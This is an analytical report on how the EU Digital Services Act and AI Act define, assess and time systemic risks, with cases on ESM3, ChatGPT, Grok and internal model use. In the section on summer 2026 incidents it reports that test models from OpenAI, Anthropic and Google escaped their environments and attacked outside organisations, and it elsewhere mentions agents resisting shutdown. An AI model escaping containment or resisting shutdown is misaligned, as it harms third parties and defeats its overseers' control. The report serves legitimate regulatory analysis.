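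The evidence for real danger is thin, however. Qureshi and colleagues rated the steps using their own judgement, based on the model's documentation, and ran no experiments. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

Their legal argument is stronger. A model must be general-purpose before it can enter the top category. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not fit that description. The Act itself is more open, since Recital 98 refers to models with at least a billion parameters and Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input and output. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate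 ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b).

The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest ESM3 model, which looks wrong. For a model of that size trained on the 771 billion tokens the paper lists, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale would have needed some 127 trillion tokens to reach the stated figure. The figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, falls below even the 10^23 guideline, and the Commission would have to disregard compute as well as drop the language test to cover it.

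Qureshi and colleagues would prefer an immediate designation together with new guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous specialised model without first calling it general-purpose. The amendment would be the cleaner solution for ESM3, though the Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it.

### Has the Commission changed the threshold?

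Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold by delegated act when technology makes this necessary. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave less priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

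The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July, incorporates the Digital Omnibus, which did not change the threshold.

Changing the computing-power threshold would not satisfy all the critics. Raising it to 10^26 floating-point operations would spare companies whose models are now ordinary, but it would also exempt Llama 3.1 405B and leave DeepSeek-V3 even further below the threshold. Lowering it would cover more of the efficient models, but also many that pose little risk. Only the case-by-case criteria can both leave out low-risk models and include risky ones trained with less computing power, and the Commission had given those criteria lower priority.

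### ChatGPT under both laws

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a product that may meet both tests. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in that category. It has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. As of early December 2026, its systemic-risk duties had not yet begun.

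The growth of ChatGPT's search function shows how late a law that counts users can take effect. The function had 11.2 million monthly EU users in October 2024 and averaged 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The average for the next six months was 120.4 million, far above the threshold, but the Commission took almost another year to designate it, and the four-month grace period followed. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page lists an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

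These numbers cover only search. According to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Euronews, 2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts, including by searching the web. It is unclear how far the designation extends to ordinary conversation. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) takes the narrow view that it covers the retrieval of information. A request for the names of local election candidates would fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for might not.

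*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) supports a broader risk assessment. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Article 34 also covers systems "related" to the service, which could include the chat function. This reading fits the article's wording better, since the same interface delivers both search and chat answers. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, though, OpenAI can defend a narrower assessment.

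The AI Act applies to the models behind ChatGPT. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named OpenAI among the companies whose models come under the rules, but did not specify which models are in the systemic-risk category. Outsiders cannot calculate the computing power used to train OpenAI's flagship models because the company does not publish their parameter and token counts. They are probably above the threshold, since Meta passed it in 2024.

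Each status can change without the other. If OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT with a new one above the threshold, it has to notify the Commission again under the AI Act, but the DSA designation stays. If Europeans abandoned ChatGPT for a competitor, the designation would eventually lapse, but the model would remain in the AI Act's systemic-risk category.

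## What counts as a systemic risk under each law?

The DSA lists kinds of systemic risk without defining the term. The AI Act defines it, and the AI code names four risks that every signatory must assess. As a result, the two laws treat some of the same harms differently, including discrimination and sexual deepfakes.

### The DSA's four categories

Article 34(1) of the DSA names four categories of risk:

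- **Illegal content.** This covers the spread of material such as child sexual abuse images. Recital 80 extends it to illegal activities, such as the sale of banned products, but Hacker and colleagues read the recital as requiring that the service spread or amplify them.
- **Fundamental rights.** These are the rights in the EU's Charter, including privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination.
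- **Civic discourse, elections and public security.** The recitals give little guidance here, which Hacker and colleagues put down to disagreement among member states about platforms' responsibility for political speech.
- **Gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being.** Recital 83 gives examples such as addictive design and health disinformation.

Only the first category is limited to illegal content. A video claiming that a measles vaccine causes infertility may be lawful, but the platform still has to consider its effect on public health. The second category is legally unusual because the Charter mainly binds public authorities. Hacker and colleagues call it controversial to assume that Charter rights also apply between a private platform and its users.

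Article 34(2) requires providers to consider how their recommender and moderation systems, other algorithms, terms of service, advertising systems and handling of data affect systemic risks. For example, a single video about an extreme diet is hardly a systemic risk, but if the recommender shows teenagers twenty such videos in a row because they tend to watch them to the end, the assessment has to cover that. The platform could reduce the risk by changing the feed without removing any videos.

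### The AI Act's definition

Samwald and colleagues, who led the drafting of the AI code's safety chapter, list all three elements of Article 3(65) of the AI Act as essential characteristics of a systemic risk.

**The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities**, those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read "specific":

1. The kind of risk exists only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can already give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
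2. The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a danger counts if a new model makes it much more likely or much worse.
3. The risk comes from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have them too. Writing text would be enough, and many everyday harms would count.

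Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second is the law. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities, and the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities go beyond ordinary text or image generation. But the second reading has the awkward consequence that dangerous medical advice isn't a systemic risk if an old model and a new one are equally likely to give it, however many people it hurts.

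**The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.** This impact can come from the models' reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. On a narrow reading, "market" means commerce, so AI-generated lies in an election would count only if they could be shown to have an economic effect. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading in which fundamental rights are among the rules that make up the market, so serious damage to them counts. They admit that the wording doesn't settle the matter and would rather delete the requirement.

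**The risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.** The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. If a model regularly writes insecure code, for example, hundreds of software firms may ship the same flaw. This requirement fits other dangers less well. If someone gets help with a nerve agent directly from the developer's own chatbot, the danger hasn't spread along the chain. The AI code still classes this danger as systemic, and the most likely justification is that every product built on the model could offer the same help.

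### Spreading content and enabling harm

Hacker and colleagues describe risk as spreading horizontally under the DSA, from user to user, and vertically under the AI Act, from the model into the services built on it. This difference affects what a company has to look for.

Instructions for making a bomb appear on a video platform only if somebody posts them, and the platform contributes by letting them circulate or by recommending them. The provider can study the posts, the accounts and the number of views. An AI model can write new instructions for one person in a private conversation, so there may be no post to remove and no audience to count. Its provider has to consider how the model could help somebody who wanted to cause harm.

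The AI Act also covers harm that no user intends. For example, a model working as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, might get around its restrictions or resist being shut down. The DSA has no real equivalent, because its categories mostly concern what people do to one another through a service and how the service's design encourages it.

The DSA is better suited than the AI Act to harm that builds up through exposure. CMPF points out that the DSA mentions media freedom and pluralism, whereas the AI Act's definition doesn't mention the media and its duties fall on developers, far from where people read the news. A feed can gradually stop showing people local newspapers without showing anyone a false or illegal post. That risk would be hard to find by testing the language model that wrote some of the posts.

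### Four specified risks, and a way back for the others

The AI code narrows the definition by naming four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model makes it significantly easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
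- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through long personalised conversations.

A signatory must assess these four risks for every model the chapter covers. It can also identify other risks under the first part of Measure 2.1, where it lists the risks its model could pose, starting with five broad types taken from Article 3(65). It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It must also consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office.

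The signatory then decides which dangers on the list are systemic. Besides the three essential characteristics, Appendix 1.2 gives six that point towards a systemic risk, such as harm that happens quickly, is hard to reverse or can be triggered by only a few people. Appendix 1.3 adds possible sources of risk, including discriminatory bias and a tendency to produce misinformation. The signatory must analyse any further systemic risk it identifies and decide whether that risk is acceptable, as it does for the four.

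So a provider must consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and stop there. It can't do that with cyber offence. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies or the AI Office will pay much attention to risks that are covered only indirectly.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The short list was different at first. Its original six categories included large-scale discrimination and the automated use of AI in research, according to *EU AI Act* (2024), comments on the first draft by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second draft separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration". By the third draft, in March 2025, companies could choose whether to assess certain risks, including those to fundamental rights.

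That month, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology policy. They included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency. Others came from the Parliament's centre-right, liberal, social democratic and Green groups. The signatories said that making it voluntary to address these risks had never been the intention of the agreement, and that Virkkunen should reject the code if necessary.

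The negotiators' main legal argument in the letter was that the AI Act should work like the DSA. Once a platform has enough users, the DSA requires it to assess all the risks in Article 34, with no further test of whether each one is serious enough. Similarly, the negotiators argued, capability or reach determines which AI models are in the top category, and their providers must then assess every kind of risk in the definition, including risks to fundamental rights. They thought the draft code had confused the test for choosing models with the list of risks to examine. They added that only the legislature may decide the essential rules of a law, so a code can't narrow them.

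*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), made a similar argument from the AI Act's text. Article 3(65) expressly mentions fundamental rights, and Recital 110 gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), warned that outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had selected, and that the company could refuse to tell downstream providers about the rest. A European firm building a recruitment tool might then never learn that the underlying model ranks foreign-sounding names lower.

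The case for a short list starts with the word "specific" in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The AI code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, as its chairs stress in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so it makes sense to focus on dangers that those models make worse. Some of these dangers could kill many people or be impossible to reverse. They also arise from capabilities that a company can test before release. Discrimination depends more on how another company uses the model. The same model may be used in a poetry chatbot and a tool that screens job applicants, but only the screening tool can keep somebody out of work. EU equality and data protection law already apply to the employer, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk tools.

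A longer list would also make compliance more expensive and harder to predict. Hacker and colleagues report that this worry came up in the negotiations. A company with a hundred loosely defined risks to examine might write a paragraph about each and test none of them properly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as the EU's clearest statement of how it expects developers to test and secure their models. A list as broad as the DSA's would make that clarity hard to keep.

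Hugging Face disputed that the risks on the original list were so easy to test. It argued that persuasion and manipulation depend too heavily on context to measure in the model alone, and that large developers had favoured these categories because their own safety policies already covered them. It wanted to prioritise harm from careless use on a huge scale, such as a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code. It also called biological and similar weapons a remote concern and loss of control speculative. These last two claims have held up less well than the rest of the criticism, which dates from December 2024, when models were far weaker than today's.

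The negotiators are right that the Act includes fundamental rights and that a voluntary code can't take them out. Their comparison with the DSA is weaker, because the DSA separates who has the duty from what they must assess, while the AI Act puts a capability test inside the definition of the risk itself. Hacker and colleagues' proposal to separate the two would be unnecessary if the negotiators' reading were clearly correct. The final code partly addressed the critics' concerns by requiring companies to draw on the wider examples, but it lets companies decide which of those risks are systemic.

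### Discrimination and cyberattacks under both laws

Large-scale discrimination clearly counts as a systemic risk under the DSA because Article 34(1)(b) names it. If a social network shows engineering jobs mainly to men, its provider must assess the effect, whether an advanced AI model or a simple advertising rule causes it.

Under the AI Act, whether large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk depends on whether advanced models discriminate more. Hacker and colleagues find mixed evidence. Training with human feedback can reduce some open bias in larger models, but hidden bias, such as associating certain jobs with men, seems to increase with size in some model families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination counts, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. They add that biased hiring and lending distort the market.

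The better argument for treating bias as a risk "specific" to advanced capabilities is that people give more capable models harder tasks. An employer might let an advanced model reject applicants without a human check, but would never have trusted an older model to do so. A bias of the same size then does more damage because of what the model can do. The argument from wide use is open to challenge because reach belongs to the second element of the definition. If popularity were enough to make a risk "specific" to advanced capabilities, the first element would exclude very little.

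A capability for cyberattacks is the reverse case. Suppose an older model can explain a known software flaw, while a new one can find unknown flaws in a hospital's network and write the code to exploit them. The new model makes a successful attack much more likely, so the risk counts as "specific" under the second reading. Such attacks would clearly affect the market, products built on the model can pass the capability on, and the AI code requires every signatory to assess the risk.

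The DSA would only partly cover a model's ability to help with hacking. A platform must deal with users who share stolen passwords or illegal hacking tools, and a serious threat to public security could fall under the DSA's third category of systemic risk. But the DSA would not cover a model that helps one hacker in private, because nothing spreads among users.

As models improve, a harm can fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, are an example. Chelli and colleagues (2024), whom Hacker and colleagues cite, measured a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. If better models make fewer errors, hallucinations are hardly specific to those models, as the AI Act's definition requires. The errors of better models could still do more harm, since a false claim is easier to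 believe in fluent prose with plausible sources, but Hacker and colleagues see only limited room to treat hallucinations as a systemic risk under the Act. The DSA covers hallucinations once they appear on a very large service and threaten, for example, an election.

| Harm | DSA | AI Act definition | AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Named in Art. 34(1)(b) | Arguable | Example to consider |
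| Help with cyberattacks | Partly, through illegal content or public security | Covered | Specified risk |
| Hallucinations | Covered on very large services if they harm a listed interest | Doubtful | Possible source of risk |

### Grok: a model inside a platform

X has built the chatbot Grok into its social network since 2024, according to *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) by SCL, a British technology law society. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could tell Grok to undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

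The Commission opened a DSA investigation into X on 26 January 2026. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) names three kinds of risk: illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. These fall under the first and fourth categories of Article 34(1). The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a separate risk assessment before adding Grok's functions.

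According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Commission also widened an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok. Grok may have contributed to the harm both by generating images and, through the recommender system, by affecting who saw them.

X had published three annual risk reports by then, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. Article 34 expressly covers related systems, so X would need a good reason for leaving out a chatbot that users could call up in an ordinary post. The Commission hadn't reached a decision by early December 2026.

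The images were less clearly a systemic risk under the AI Act. The AI code lists both child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent as examples to consider. But Hacker and colleagues note that much less advanced image models can also undress people in photographs. A provider could argue, on the second reading of "specific", that its advanced model added little to an existing danger. The affair reached its scale largely because a mass audience could use the tool for free by typing a few words.

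Recital 118 makes this worse by presuming that the DSA covers models built into very large platforms. Read literally, the presumption holds even if the platform did not do its DSA assessment properly. A court might well reject that reading, but until one does, a company could leave a model out of its DSA report and still cite the DSA in its answer to the AI Office. Hacker and colleagues propose that companies assess the model, the platform and the combination of the two.

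Lawmakers responded with a ban that doesn't use the idea of systemic risk. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban applies to small apps as well as to Grok, and nobody has to prove that the harm is specific to advanced models. Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than enforcing those that X already had to follow. National authorities have to enforce the ban, and 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for doing so (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*,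 2026).

### Are the lists too vague?

Palumbo argues that both laws' lists are in effect open-ended. Platforms must assess the DSA's four categories, but other risks may qualify case by case. The AI Act's seemingly closed list includes "society as a whole", which could cover unemployment or inequality caused by automation. Neither Article 34(1) nor Article 3(65) mentions climate change, for example, yet Hacker and colleagues think it can fall under both. They link it to public health under the DSA and to the heavy energy use of the most advanced models under the AI Act.

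Even a listed risk can be interpreted in two ways. Palumbo asks whether a systemic risk to fundamental rights consists of many violations of individual rights or of damage to the social conditions people need to exercise those rights. Suppose a chatbot reveals some users' medical questions. On the first view, the company counts the people whose privacy it violated. On the second, it also has to consider people who stop asking about their health because they no longer trust such services. The two assessments could lead to different safeguards.

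More research may not settle such differences. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario (2025) call this the "convergence problem", in which experts from different fields can describe the same risk in incompatible but legitimate ways, and neither the platforms nor the regulator has a principled way to choose between them. If false posts circulate before an election, a computer scientist might measure how far they spread, a political scientist might study whether they changed any votes, and a lawyer might consider whether removing them would violate free speech. A platform can pick the method that makes its risk look smallest without doing anything plainly wrong.

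In *The DSA’s Systemic Risk Framework*, Jóźwiak summarises a March 2025 workshop of researchers and civil society groups. They found that platforms' first reports started from the DSA's four risk categories but used inconsistent methods and made little effort to define systemic risk. Some participants suggested a narrow definition with benchmarks for risk assessments and a broad one for researchers' data requests. Many others preferred to keep the concept open, because a narrow definition adopted too early could exclude harms not yet understood.

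The AI code in effect takes the narrow approach to its four specified risks, which helps with some of them. Experts may disagree about how likely a cyberattack is, but they can agree on whether a model broke into a test network. Harmful manipulation is much more like the DSA's risk to civic discourse. A test can show that a chatbot changes people's minds in a conversation, but somebody still has to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation and how much manipulation would damage an election.

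## When must risks be assessed, and does the duty reach models still in testing?

A large platform must assess its risks once a year and before certain launches. AI providers have no yearly deadline. Their duty applies throughout each model's development and use, but lawyers disagree about whether it starts with training or only with release. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

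### The platform calendar

Under the DSA, a provider must complete its first risk assessment within four months of the Commission notifying it of its designation, and a new one at least once a year after that. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, so the Commission can check what the company knew when it made a decision.

The DSA also requires a provider to assess its systemic risks before deploying any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It doesn't define "critical impact", and the provider makes the initial decision on whether a feature qualifies. Many product changes fall between a new colour scheme, which obviously doesn't qualify, and a new way of ranking videos for children, which obviously does.

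The Commission enforced this rule against TikTok in 2024. That April, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points, which they could exchange for vouchers, for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. On 17 April the Commission demanded the risk assessment that should have preceded the launch and gave TikTok 24 hours to produce it. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, citing the danger of addiction, especially for children, and said it intended to suspend the programme while it investigated. TikTok itself suspended the programme two days later. It then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute. The Commission made these promises legally binding on 5 August and closed the case, without a fine or a finding that TikTok had broken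 the law.

The Commission could move this fast because it began by asking for a risk assessment. Proving that points for watching videos make people addicted might have taken years. The Commission made no allowance for TikTok having started in only two countries, and the DSA has no general exemption for trials. But because TikTok gave in, the Commission has not explained in a final decision what makes an impact critical. The same question has come up again with Grok, where the Commission is examining whether X had to give it a risk assessment before adding the chatbot's functions.

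### The AI calendar

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no timetable, except that providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Most of the dates come from the AI code and so apply to its signatories.

The Act sets the first deadline, which is for notification. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), expects a provider to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run, the main run that gives the model its general abilities. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week notification period, so a company that decides on 1 March to train a model using 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP must give notice by 15 March, even if training starts in May.

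A provider that argues its model poses no systemic risk must still meet its duties while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the systemic-risk category, so it rejects the possibility, raised by Hacker and colleagues, that near-perfect safeguards could free a provider from Article 55.

A signatory must confirm its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release. In the framework, the company must set its own trigger points for running lighter tests during development, which it can define by training compute, elapsed time or the number of people with access. For example, it could run automated hacking tests each time the training compute doubles, and again before its own staff start using the model. If the results are worrying, it has to look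 more closely or carry out a full assessment early.

A company must complete a full assessment before releasing a model and give the AI Office the Model Report by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send a short interim report instead and then has up to 15 business days to complete the full one. The Office hears about a model months before the public does but may not receive the main evidence on its safety until release. Unlike a medicines regulator, which approves drugs before they are sold, the Office doesn't approve models in advance.

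After release, the signatory must update the report whenever it has reason to think its case for an acceptable risk no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained access to new tools. For its most capable models on the market, it must also do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. Serious incidents have their own deadlines, counted from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

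- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

### A feed and a model side by side

Suppose a video platform plans a new feed for teenagers at the same time as an AI company plans a new model.

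| Stage | Feed for teenagers | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No separate assessment is due yet. The platform knows how teenagers use its current feed. | The provider notifies the Commission. It knows the planned compute and can forecast some test results from smaller models. |
| Building | The platform can try the design on a few volunteers. | The provider runs lighter tests at its trigger points and can see some dangerous abilities emerge. |
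| Just before launch | The platform must finish an assessment if the feed is likely to have a critical impact. It still has to guess how millions of teenagers will react. | The provider finishes the full assessment. It knows what the model did in tests, but not everything outsiders will build with it. |
| After launch | The platform soon has data on viewing times and complaints, and covers the feed in its next yearly assessment. | The provider sees how people use the model on its own services, reports serious incidents and updates the Model Report. |

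An AI provider can learn more about its product's risks before launch than a platform can. Laboratory tests can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but a feed's effect on teenagers' sleep appears only once teenagers use it. After launch, the platform is usually better placed because it holds the data on its users and can quickly switch the feed off, whereas an AI company that has published its model's weights can't recall the copies. The European Commission therefore warns, in its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, that providers of open-source models with systemic risk may need to assess and reduce the risks before release.

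### Does the duty begin before release?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model from the AI Act until the company places the model on the market. The 2026 amendments left this exemption in place. But Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. A company that trains a model for six months before releasing it therefore seems to be both exempt from the Act and bound by it during that time.

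The case for a narrow duty rests on the AI Act being product legislation, as Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). He said it revolves around placing products on the market or putting them into service. The Act's definitions support this view. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the term "general-purpose AI model", and under Article 3(3) a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. Read literally, these definitions mean that there is no general-purpose model and no provider before release, so nobody can owe the duties in Article 55. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25*, the exemption extends beyond pure science to "product-oriented" research and testing, meaning work on something the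 company intends to sell. A general page by the European Commission also describes research and development before release as outside the Act, without qualification.

On this reading, the word "development" in Article 55 refers to where a risk comes from, not when the provider has to act. If somebody planted a hidden instruction in the training data, for example, the provider would have to deal with it because the released model still contained it.

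The opposite reading relies on Article 52, which normally requires notification before training ends. The article thus applies the words "provider" and "general-purpose AI model" to a model that may not exist yet, so these terms can't always be limited to released models. In its questions and answers, the Commission accepts Article 2(8) as the general rule but lists notification, documentation and risk assessment as duties that apply during the development of models intended for the market. In its guidelines, the Commission says a model's life cycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run and expects continuous risk assessment from then on.

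According to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the information is valuable because it helps the AI Office anticipate a model's release. This weakens the argument from notification, since an early warning can be useful for that even if the other duties begin later. Article 55's reference to development supports the broad reading more strongly, because that reading gives it a more natural meaning, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

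If the company releases the model, the two readings have similar results. It must have assessed the risks from development by the release date, which is hard to do without testing along the way. The results differ if the model never reaches the market, or if something goes wrong during testing and the Commission wants to intervene immediately.

The Commission's guidelines also make the exemption narrower than Article 2(8) suggests, because they treat everything a provider later makes from the same pre-training run as the same model. Suppose a company releases a model in March and in June tests a more capable version trained further from the same base. In the Commission's view, the June version counts as a model already on the market, so an exemption for testing "prior to" release should no longer cover it. The company would need a new pre-training run to use the exemption again.

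### Models used only inside the company

AI companies often use a model themselves before anyone else can. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Other models may never be released. The greatest concern is that companies will use their best models to design and train the next ones, and that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it.

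A California law, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The AI Act is less clear, but Pistillo finds four possible ways to bring internal use within its scope.

The phrase "putting into service" is one way the Act could apply to AI used only inside a company. Under Article 3(11), it includes supplying an AI system for the company's own use in the EU. If an American company gave an internal coding assistant to its engineers in Dublin, the Act could apply to that assistant. But the phrase covers only AI systems, meaning finished tools, not models on their own.

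The duty could also reach models still in testing through a wide interpretation of "placing on the market". Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is on the market if its maker uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that screened the conversations of European chatbot users would probably meet this test. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal, inessential purposes, but the Commission's questions and answers do not extend this exception to models with systemic risk.

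The other two routes are Article 2(1)(b), which covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system, and Article 2(1)(c), which covers companies elsewhere if anyone uses their systems' output in the EU. An assistant that a company runs in California could therefore fall under the Act if the company's Dublin office relied on the assistant's reports.

A company might argue that its internal model falls under Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. However, according to the recital text published by the Future of Life Institute, other AI systems remain covered even if people use them for research. A model that a company intends to sell, but for now uses in its own research, therefore shouldn't qualify. It is less clear whether a model built only to carry out AI research would.

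Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal use unless Article 2(6) applies, while testing before internal use is arguably exempt. This distinction is hard to apply when engineers try out a new model on their real work, because they are testing it and using it at the same time. Coverage is also uncertain if a company uses a model only in its California offices, for work unconnected with any European product or person, since none of these routes would clearly apply.

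### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) says Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed a similar case involving three companies. These models affected outsiders before their makers placed them on the EU market, and Articles 2 and 55 leave unclear whether the duty to assess risks applies at that stage.

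Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews's report, adds that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

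The comparison is intuitive, but the Act's text gives it little support. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose model breaks into a server isn't supplying the model to the server's owner. The exception in Article 2(8) for testing in real-world conditions doesn't add much support, because it seems to concern planned trials, such as a hospital testing a diagnostic tool on patients. Gori sees a parallel in EU product liability law, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. The dispute is then whether that argument is enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

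The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on the company's preparations. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The failure would then be the decision to run a dangerous test without adequate containment, and it would not matter whether the escape amounted to a release. This argument still depends on the broad reading of Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the AI code, in which they promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. But the Commission says that the code can't extend the duties in the Act, so their promise doesn't determine what the Act covers.

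The Commission has already taken a broad view of incident reporting. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report required under the Act about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the exemption covered everything that happens in testing, the Act would not have required a report.

Under the narrow reading, a company could retire a model after an accident of this kind, never release it and so never owe an assessment of it under Article 55. Other laws would still apply, because Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with the rest of EU law. But laws against hacking cover the break-in and don't require a company to check beforehand whether its model could get out.

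## What evidence shows that a platform or a model is dangerous?

A platform company can look for harm among the millions of people who already use its service, but it often can't tell whether the service caused it. Tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company has used it, but the company then has to guess how often people will use that ability to cause harm.

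### Harm among a platform's users

The simplest evidence is a count. A platform can count how many people saw a banned video before its moderators took it down, and it can survey a sample of teenagers about whether strangers have sent them unwanted messages. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* recommends using such surveys, which Snap and Instagram already carry out, in risk assessments.

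Counts and surveys show that people are harmed, but they rarely show why. Teenagers who spend four hours a night on a video app may sleep badly because of the app, or they may open it because they can't sleep.

Platforms can separate the two more easily than outsiders can because they constantly run experiments on their users. Before a company changes a feature for everyone, it often shows the new version to a random group and compares that group with the rest (A/B testing). A platform that tested a bedtime reminder this way would know within weeks whether it got teenagers off the app.

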